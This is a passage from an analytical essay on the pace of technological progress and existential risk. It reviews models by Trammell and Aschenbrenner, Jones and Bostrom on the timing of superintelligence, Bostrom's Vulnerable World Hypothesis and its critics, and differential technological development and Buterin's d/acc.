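| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 80% |
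| 1.4 | 0.071 | 0.07 | 0.141 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 60% |

The safest pace is about 1.4 discoveries a year, where the risk from old weapons equals the risk from making new discoveries. A world that makes one discovery every ten years lives with its old weapons for a thousand years, while one that makes ten a year is rid of them in a decade but runs far more risk in its laboratories. The safest pace would double if the background hazard were four times as high, and halve if each discovery were four times as dangerous.

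So the safest speed can be above zero but finite, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded in December 2025. They add that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the example, slowing down still helps at every pace above 1.4 discoveries a year. 2PM quotes their point about state risk and concludes that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions", which doesn't follow.

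The example also relies on the assumption that the hundredth discovery ends the background danger. If the old weapons remained just as threatening afterwards, hurrying would add risk in the laboratory without reducing the risk outside it. Anyone who wants to speed up a risky technology because the world is already dangerous therefore has to explain how the technology would reduce that danger.

### How much risk is a longer life worth?

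Some economists ask instead how much danger people should accept in return for what a technology offers. In the second half of the working paper, Jones considers an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent if γ is 2, and up to 1.9 percent if γ is 3. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would raise these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because consumption alone can add only so much to a life.

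Better medicine changes the answer far more than greater wealth does. If the same AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limits for 10 percent growth rise to 29 and 26.5 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and existential risk are "in the same units". A person is trading one risk of death for another, so the benefit doesn't shrink the way the value of extra consumption does as people get richer.

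Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, since a single gamble then puts a very long future at stake. But in one of Jones's examples, where AI also halves the death rate, it pushes the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all later generations would also live longer.

Jones acknowledges that his calculations treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as no worse than a one-in-ten chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same, and that many people would disagree. He also acknowledges that they leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in an online extension of *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting a programming error in August 2025, found that pausing was sometimes best.

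Growiec and Prettner are much more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare scenarios, from abundance to extinction, for what follows the arrival of AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, they find that if people dislike risk as much as research suggests, the acceptable chance of extinction is below one in a hundred thousand. Even people who mind risk much less would give up over 90 percent of consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world should spend far more on AI safety than it does.

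Their limit is thousands of times lower than Jones's 29 percent. Both numbers describe how much danger from AI would be worth accepting, given certain assumptions about benefits and preferences, not how dangerous AI is. Small changes in those assumptions change the answer enormously.

### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about existential risk, argues that superintelligence could be worth the danger because it could lengthen people's lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill him. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

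The analogy depends on a person-affecting premise, meaning that Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. They will all die without some medical revolution, so each resembles the patient, but humanity as a whole does not, because new people are born as others die.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Let p be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

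(1−p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

At a risk of 90 percent, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 140, even though humanity will very probably go extinct. If superintelligence added only twenty years to the average life, the highest risk that would not reduce life expectancy would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The benefit in this model is longer lives, which may come with a steep rise in existential risk. Bostrom expects superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new weapons, but the 97 percent figure does not depend on that. His argument therefore gives little support to the claim that faster technology makes humanity safer.

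Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, so the question becomes when to launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research prevents more harm than the delay causes. On his premise the delay causes a lot of harm, because people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 percent of them die each year while waiting. For someone who cared only about humanity's survival, a year's delay would be only one twenty-fifth as harmful if the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch would end it.

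The table applies both standards to a superintelligence that would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if launched today. The first column gives the proportion by which safety research reduces that risk each year.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait for the life expectancy of people alive now | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | about 170 years |
| 10% | about 9 years | about 38 years |
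| 90% | under 2 years | about 3 years |

An early launch is better for people alive now if safety research is either very slow or very fast, as Bostrom also finds. Slow research achieves little before they die, and fast research soon makes the danger small. But for humanity's survival, slow research is a reason to wait much longer.

Bostrom's more detailed models change these results. People who discount the future, or who value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, should usually wait longer. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time. If medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, the case for haste would weaken considerably. For instance, if age-related decline fell by 90 percent within five years, a fifty-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a ten-year wait would today.

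Bostrom also supposes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system. They learn very quickly for the first weeks or months and still fast for about a year after that, and then progress tails off. Under that assumption, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then hold it back for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the length of the pause should depend on how the system does in safety tests, which only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. The advice to develop quickly depends on this burst of learning, which Bostrom assumes and cannot yet measure.

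### Whose operation is it?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position Bostrom reaches "abhorrent". He is struck that a philosopher known for stressing the enormous number of people who might live in the future now counts only those alive today. Bostrom says openly that he does this, and that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. Häggström regards these caveats as a way to escape responsibility, because they let Bostrom publish a bold conclusion and, when somebody attacks it, reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

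Bostrom answered readers who made similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and so deserved working out. In earlier papers he had worked out the opposite view, which counts all possible future people. He also argued that governments already act on an even narrower view than the person-affecting one, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future or in other countries.

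That last reply is true but limited. As one reader pointed out, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive does well. Another reader suggested testing the case where people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where the risk falls by 10 percent a year, this modest altruism lengthens the best wait from about nine years to about twenty and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

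Häggström's other objections would stand even if only living people mattered. One is that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but many people also want things this measure leaves out, such as a future for humanity after their own deaths. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, and reasons that old people's wishes for their grandchildren and young people's wishes for their grandparents roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that his own concern is for generations not yet born, which the calculation excludes. He also suspects that most people would think it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life.

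Häggström is most troubled that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient who chooses an operation risks his own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people, including children and everyone who would have refused. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, which even he considers excessive, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

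## Could there be an invention with no defence?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked whether people might one day invent something that would wreck civilisation almost regardless of who invented it or why.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have so far drawn mostly white balls, some grey ones and no black one, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than careful policy. He writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent", so people could not put a black ball back after drawing it.

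### Easy nukes

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

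In that world, Szilard would want to keep his idea secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could also confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under a regime of informants, police raids and executions on the spot. In his pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and electric current.

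The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is the difficulty of making the material, not the cost of the energy. The scientist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that a one-kiloton explosion releases about as much energy as a million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale prices. Nobody could have known in advance that the material would be so difficult to make.

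### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present state of the world, which has three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* No state can watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
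- *Limited global governance.* The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than twice the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Civilisation might still recover from such an event, so devastation need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom sets the threshold there because he thinks a disaster well short of extinction could justify drastic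 measures to prevent it.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed. A period of vulnerability ends when someone develops affordable protection. If no protection is possible, the world remains permanently vulnerable, and only a change in how people govern themselves can prevent devastation.

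### Where countermeasures fail

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, numbered 1, 2a, 2b and 0. Technology can help with most of them, but the difficulty is different in each case.

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type 1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably use it to devastate civilisation. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen able to kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

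A defence against Type 1 attacks has to work almost everywhere and almost every time. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion people, that would be over 8,000 attackers. A defence that stopped 99 percent of them would still leave about eighty ruined cities. It would be useless against the pathogen, because to have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts, a defence could let through only about one in 76,000. Vaccines and masks could do better, since they would weaken every attack at once, but only if they reached people before the pathogen did.

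Type 2a arises when powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". He imagines a world where navies can easily track missile submarines, one nuclear explosion can destroy other nuclear weapons over a much wider area than in reality, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time. Whichever side attacked first would then survive fairly unharmed, and mutual fear could start a war that neither side wanted. Technology can help by making retaliation certain, as missile submarines did in the Cold War, but only until somebody learns to find the submarines. It can also make matters worse, because a large force of missiles in hardened silos protects its owner against a surprise attack but might also enable the owner to launch one.

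In Type 2b, a great many people each do slight damage because it benefits them, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3. He adds that fossil fuels could have been cheaper and clean energy more expensive, and that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might have to be infeasible for the warming to threaten civilisation. These conditions rule out the countermeasures that would otherwise work best. If clean energy were cheaper than coal, people would lose the incentive to burn coal without having to become more altruistic, which is what Weinberg wanted from a technological fix.

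Without such an invention, even a small private gain could cause disaster. Bostrom guesses that half the world's population might take part in the harmful activity to save less than 1 percent of their income. Doubling people's altruism, so that it took a saving of 2 percent rather than 1 percent to tempt them, would prevent disaster only if the saving lay between those two figures.

Type 0 covers accidents. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. In 1954, American scientists predicted that their Castle Bravo test would yield about 6 megatons and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If the atmosphere had been easy to ignite and the earlier calculations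 had contained a similar mistake, the 1945 test would have ended life on Earth.

Bostrom does not consider this a pure case of Type 0, because even if the Americans had known of a 1 percent risk, they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Rivalry would then have been partly to blame. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a hidden error. Such an accident would kill everyone who might invent a countermeasure. People could only study the danger beforehand, and that would help only if everyone able to run the experiment waited for the findings.

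### Four routes to stability

Bostrom considers four ways to prevent a black ball from devastating civilisation. People could restrict technological development, change human motives, police individuals much more effectively or govern relations between states much more effectively.

He calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". His definition of technology includes scientific ideas and ways of organising people, so a halt would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He doubts that anyone could do this, and thinks the permanent stagnation that would follow would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours avoiding especially dangerous work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply, and trying to develop protective technology first.

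Some scientists say that if they don't make a dangerous discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if their work made no difference to when the discovery came, it would be a waste of time and money. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology is dangerous until a defence is ready. But delay won't solve the problem if attackers still have the advantage when technology has advanced as far as it can.

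Changing motives could help when only a few governments have the dangerous technology. It would help much less against individuals, since one remaining attacker might be enough. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation with a new weapon is between one and ten thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the number of willing attackers from ten thousand to five thousand would then lower the risk by about 7.5 percent.

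That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks that the two together would protect civilisation against most vulnerabilities, and that people could then safely keep developing technology even if his hypothesis is true.

### Surveillance as a technological cure

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what such policing might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how governments might use the system.

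He calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of global output. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not predict that the cost will fall that far, but he thinks cheaper cameras, data storage and computing may soon make such a system affordable. He adds that at that price, it would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

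Bostrom's main remedy is therefore technological. Someone could accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and conclude that surveillance technology should advance faster. Nielsen finds this "technological solutionism" among almost everyone who thinks about these dangers, and in most of his own proposals. It makes him uneasy because it transfers power to the people who design and build the technology.

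Surveillance would do little about a safe first strike, because the danger there comes from governments. Bostrom thinks that tighter control at home might even make war between states more likely. He also doubts that governments would cooperate in time, since they acknowledged the danger of nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. A new vulnerability might leave only hours or days to respond, for example if a blogger worked out how anybody could turn a newly published result into a weapon. The surveillance system would therefore have to exist beforehand, at least on standby.

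Bostrom calls a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. It could protect a despotic government from rebellion. If the rulers of a world government adopted a harmful ideology, they might never let anyone try an alternative. In a footnote, he imagines rulers with AI police to suppress revolts and robots to replace workers, who would therefore have less to lose by killing much of their own population.

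He suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a crisis. But he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against.

This leaves a large gap, because the remedy could do more lasting harm than the danger. Civilisation might recover from the death of 15 percent of humanity, but not from a permanent worldwide tyranny. Suppose a surveillance system removed a 10 percent chance of devastation but carried a 1 percent chance of permanent tyranny. Someone concerned only with humanity's long-term prospects should reject it unless they thought civilisation had at least a 10 percent chance of never recovering from such a devastation.

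### Is the world really vulnerable?

Many objections to Bostrom concern surveillance and, even if correct, would not refute his hypothesis. The economist Robin Hanson questions the evidence for the hypothesis itself in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He doubts that technology is making it easier for individuals and small groups to cause great harm, and had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or anything else. Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg reported that, by one index of lethality, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally deadly per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

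These observations count against a gradual drift towards Type 1 vulnerability, but they are weaker evidence against a sudden jump. Nielsen calls simple, cheap instructions that could cause a catastrophe "recipes for ruin", and he imagines a planet whose inhabitants are unaware of one. The air there is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and the sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Nobody has ever seen a fire. Once the inhabitants understand enough chemistry, however, anyone could ignite the sand with a little oxygen and an intense spark. The burning magnesium would release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but on such a planet the data would show no fires before the one that destroyed everything.

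Some people argue that if an easy recipe for ruin existed, it would already have turned up by chance. Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, whereas people who understand chemistry can look for the dangerous ones. He admits that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns every technology people might ever invent. But the opposite view, which he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", also needs an argument, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious.

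### Does every danger have an antidote?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay defending rapid progress and political liberty, allows that the urn may contain black balls but assumes that each has an antidote among the white ones. Against bioterrorism, the antidote might be cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system. It argues that if more people draw from the urn at once, an antidote is more likely to arrive before or with the danger, and that drawing faster shortens any period in which the danger exists without its antidote.

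The first of these effects is real but often small. Suppose an urn holds a hundred balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together 9 percent of the time, and the black ball still comes first about 45 percent of the time. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, people who draw one at a time have about one chance in a thousand of getting every antidote before its black ball. So a world full of antidotes could still be very dangerous if people needed each one in advance.

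The argument from speed is stronger, provided society can survive for some years after drawing a black ball. It is essentially Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about time.

In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one reader objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may have to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while defenders may have to maintain protection everywhere. The author replied that an antidote is by definition cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both appear together. For example, if a virus cost $5 per infection, a vaccine might have to cost $1 a dose to count as an antidote.

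The argument works under this definition, but its main assumption becomes much harder to believe. The essay defends the assumption partly by supposing that white balls outnumber black ones by at least 500 million to one. But even a vast number of useful inventions might not include one that stops a particular weapon. In the discussion, the author conceded that nobody could disprove the view that some technology is incompatible with civilisation in all circumstances.

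### Does an urn describe invention?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the metaphor itself in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, although new technologies grow out of existing ones in steps that engineers can explain. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about restricting technology to that of a driver whose car has broken down. The driver sees thousands of parts and no way to find the fault, but a good mechanic has a mental map of how they work together. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in a similar way, like the "tech tree" in a computer game, so that they can identify the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them.

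Bostrom had already suggested refining the metaphor by giving the balls textures that hint at their colours, or by connecting them with elastic bands so that drawing one pulls out others. Nielsen's notes imply that a ball's colour can also change, because the danger of a technology depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. New technology can also make old knowledge more dangerous, as DNA synthesis did with the published genomes of viruses.

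None of this refutes the hypothesis, which doesn't require invention to be random. Even a predictable series of discoveries could end in a devastating one. Ćirković's map might help people avoid it, but could also show an attacker where to look. Szilard had the same problem with explaining easy nukes to his colleagues. Nielsen suspects that naming a recipe for ruin may almost be enough to bring it about. He believes that early warnings about AI inspired several people to start what became leading AI companies.

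### Objections to the remedy

The second half of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would increase the danger. States have come closer than anyone else to causing devastation on the scale Bostrom describes. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. A world government would have reason to crush dissent, to suppress inventions that threatened its power and to look for black balls to use as weapons. The essay also argues that such a government would probably not use its power well, since existing states often subsidise harmful activities that they could easily discourage.

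Readers replied that the essay exaggerates what Bostrom recommends. He says only that his analysis gives a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh.

Ćirković adds that oppressive surveillance might increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is persecuted during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The novel is not evidence of how common the effect is. If it is common, Bostrom's surveillance system would produce some of the attackers it has to catch.

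In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) describe Bostrom's proposal as the most dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. They fear that a global elite would pursue its own interests while claiming to protect humanity. Hanson cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and warns against designing institutions around extreme but unlikely scenarios, because other such scenarios count against strong government.

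Nielsen shares the fear of a police state but hopes a better design is possible. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect preparations for a catastrophe while guaranteeing at least the liberties people have today. He notes that most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among parties with different motives, so he sees much room for improvement. He has not yet worked out how to build such a system.

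If the critics of surveillance are right and nobody finds a better design, the world may have no acceptable general protection against black balls. That would make the hypothesis more worrying but no less likely to be true.

### If the hypothesis is merely possible

Nobody has shown that there is a technology that would destroy civilisation by default, but even the possibility weakens the case for general acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model assumes that a society can always offset the dangers of new technology by sacrificing enough consumption. Spending could not protect a society from a weapon with no technical defence unless it paid for something like the policing Bostrom describes, and a Type 0 accident would leave no time to spend anything on protection.

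Even when a defence is possible, it may come too late. Suppose that, at the present pace, a recipe for ruin is fifty years away and the protection against it is forty years away. If everything went 50 percent faster, the protection would arrive in 27 years and the danger in 33, so the world would still be safe. But if the protection were an international inspection system that took forty years to negotiate however fast laboratories worked, the danger would arrive almost seven years before it. General acceleration is therefore not necessarily safe.

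## Can protective technology be developed ahead of dangerous technology?

Instead of speeding up technology in general, society could change the order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this policy, called differential technological development, in 2002. In 2019 he restated it as advice to delay dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies.

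### Why the order matters

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is that they will, in the sense that people will sooner or later obtain every important capability technology can give unless research effectively ceases. Sandberg offers two imaginary histories. In one, people invent vaccines before they begin long sea voyages, which would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. In the other, people develop space rockets before nuclear weapons, so some might already live away from Earth when nuclear war becomes possible.

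Suppose a new weapon is thirty years away, the defence against it is forty years away, and each year in between carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk over that gap is almost 10 percent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the risk falls to about 5 percent. If people instead delay the weapon by five years and bring the defence forward by five, both technologies still arrive, but the gap disappears.

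Sandberg thinks that speeding up protection is often easier than delaying danger, because a delay needs everybody's cooperation. If twenty laboratories could each start a harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". The same arithmetic favours protective technology, because if twenty funders each have a 10 percent chance of recognising a good defence, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one pays for it.

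### Defences, safety features and substitutes

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of technology: those that increase a risk, those that reduce it, and substitutes that carry less of it. Experiments that make a virus more transmissible increase risk. Risk-reducing technologies include defences, such as seat belts and airbags, and safety features that modify the dangerous technology itself, such as carbon capture equipment at a coal-fired power station. Solar power is a substitute for coal because it provides electricity without the emissions.

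A safer substitute for a dangerous technology works only on people who want the benefit and not the harm. No safer product will satisfy somebody who wants to start a pandemic, so differential development has to rely on defences and safety features against deliberate attackers.

Solar power is also the best-documented success. Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total shipments. Ten doublings would cut the price by almost 90 percent. Governments and companies supported solar power for decades while it was uncompetitive. As it became cheaper, sales grew and drove the price down further. A defence against a rare catastrophe has no comparable market to sustain it once the subsidies end.

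Money can also speed up a technology's development. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, though each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. He expects smaller sums to achieve the most in neglected fields, where researchers learn a great deal from the first studies. Other technologies need heavy investment before they improve much.

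Sandberg cites encryption as a case where researchers have begun work on a defence before the danger exists. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption systems, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to introduce systems that could withstand one. Conditions for developing this defence early are unusually good, because everybody knows what the attack would be and cryptographers can build on a mature field. Even so, an early start matters, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists.

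The idea has become a little more modest since 2022. Sandbrink and colleagues describe it as one way to generate policy options, which governments should then weigh more broadly. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) renames the idea and concludes that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin arrives at a similar policy in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. He points out that life expectancy rose enormously over the last century despite two world wars, and blames regulators for delaying vaccines against Covid and malaria. But he doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead people to develop the right technologies. He argues that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and that solar panels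 became cheap because concern about the climate led people to fund the research.

He divides defence into four domains:

- *Physical defence* includes missile defences, but Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more neglected. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so he wants tools that help communities live without them.
- *Biological defence* includes clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that people can make locally.
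- *Cyber defence* deals with attacks where reasonable people agree who the attacker is, such as the theft of digital money. Buterin's favourite tools include zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove that they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
- *Information defence* deals with disputes where people disagree about who the attacker is. His example is Community Notes on the social network X, which attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve it.

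The "d" in d/acc also stands for decentralisation. Buterin sees "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme power and hope that it behaves well. He polled his followers on three platforms, asking whether they would rather let one organisation monopolise a dangerous technology or delay it for everyone by ten years. They voted overwhelmingly for delay on every platform and for each of three possible monopolists.

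Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation support each other, because people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. In his 2025 essay, he argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that governments funded the gain-of-function research that may have caused Covid-19, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He also rejects schemes like Bostrom's surveillance system for this reason.

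He thinks undirected acceleration fails even when it spreads power widely. If attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. He rejects a general slowdown because people would lose the benefits of technology and those who cheated would get ahead.

Buterin has since applied the same reasoning to autonomous AI. He prefers AI tools that respond closely to their users over agents that act alone. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that in February 2026 he criticised a developer's autonomous agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI.

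### AI tools and funded projects

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the research organisation Forethought, propose changing the order in which AI applications are developed by speeding up those that would help society cope with catastrophic risks. Some would help people anticipate events, for example by making better forecasts. Others would help rivals cooperate, by negotiating agreements or checking that each side keeps them. A third group would address specific dangers, for example by automating research into AI safety. Developers could bring such tools forward by gathering specialised training data, building software around existing models or reserving computing power for them. When AI is improving quickly, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

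These applications would run on the same general models as other applications, so a system that is good at finding a compromise between two governments may also be good at manipulating one of them. The proposal therefore works best where what is scarce is specific to the protective use, such as a database of past forecasts or access to the sites covered by a treaty.

A windfall paid for much of the early work under the d/acc name. In 2021, Buterin received a large amount of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, which funded two organisations called CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief concentrated on India's Covid emergency and then on medical research there. Balvi funds riskier projects against airborne disease and requires them to be open source. Its grants have supported research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, air-quality monitoring in India and Sri Lanka, the vaccine projects RaDVaC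 and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of an epidemic. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, created a programme called def/acc.

In January 2025, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity schemes. That July he praised IRIS, a project that makes it easier to check computer chips for tampering, and a Taiwanese phone app that looks for scams without sending the user's messages elsewhere. These projects show that people will build defensive technology when somebody pays for it, but they don't yet show that it has made a catastrophe less likely. Buterin's January review gives no budgets and no measured fall in infections or successful attacks.

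### Telling protection from danger

Differential development requires judging a technology before most of its effects are visible, and people have often judged badly. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft.

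Sandberg, who tells both stories, concludes that foresight is unreliable but not hopeless. It works better when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Foresight also works better when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to learn from experience, as they did with cars.

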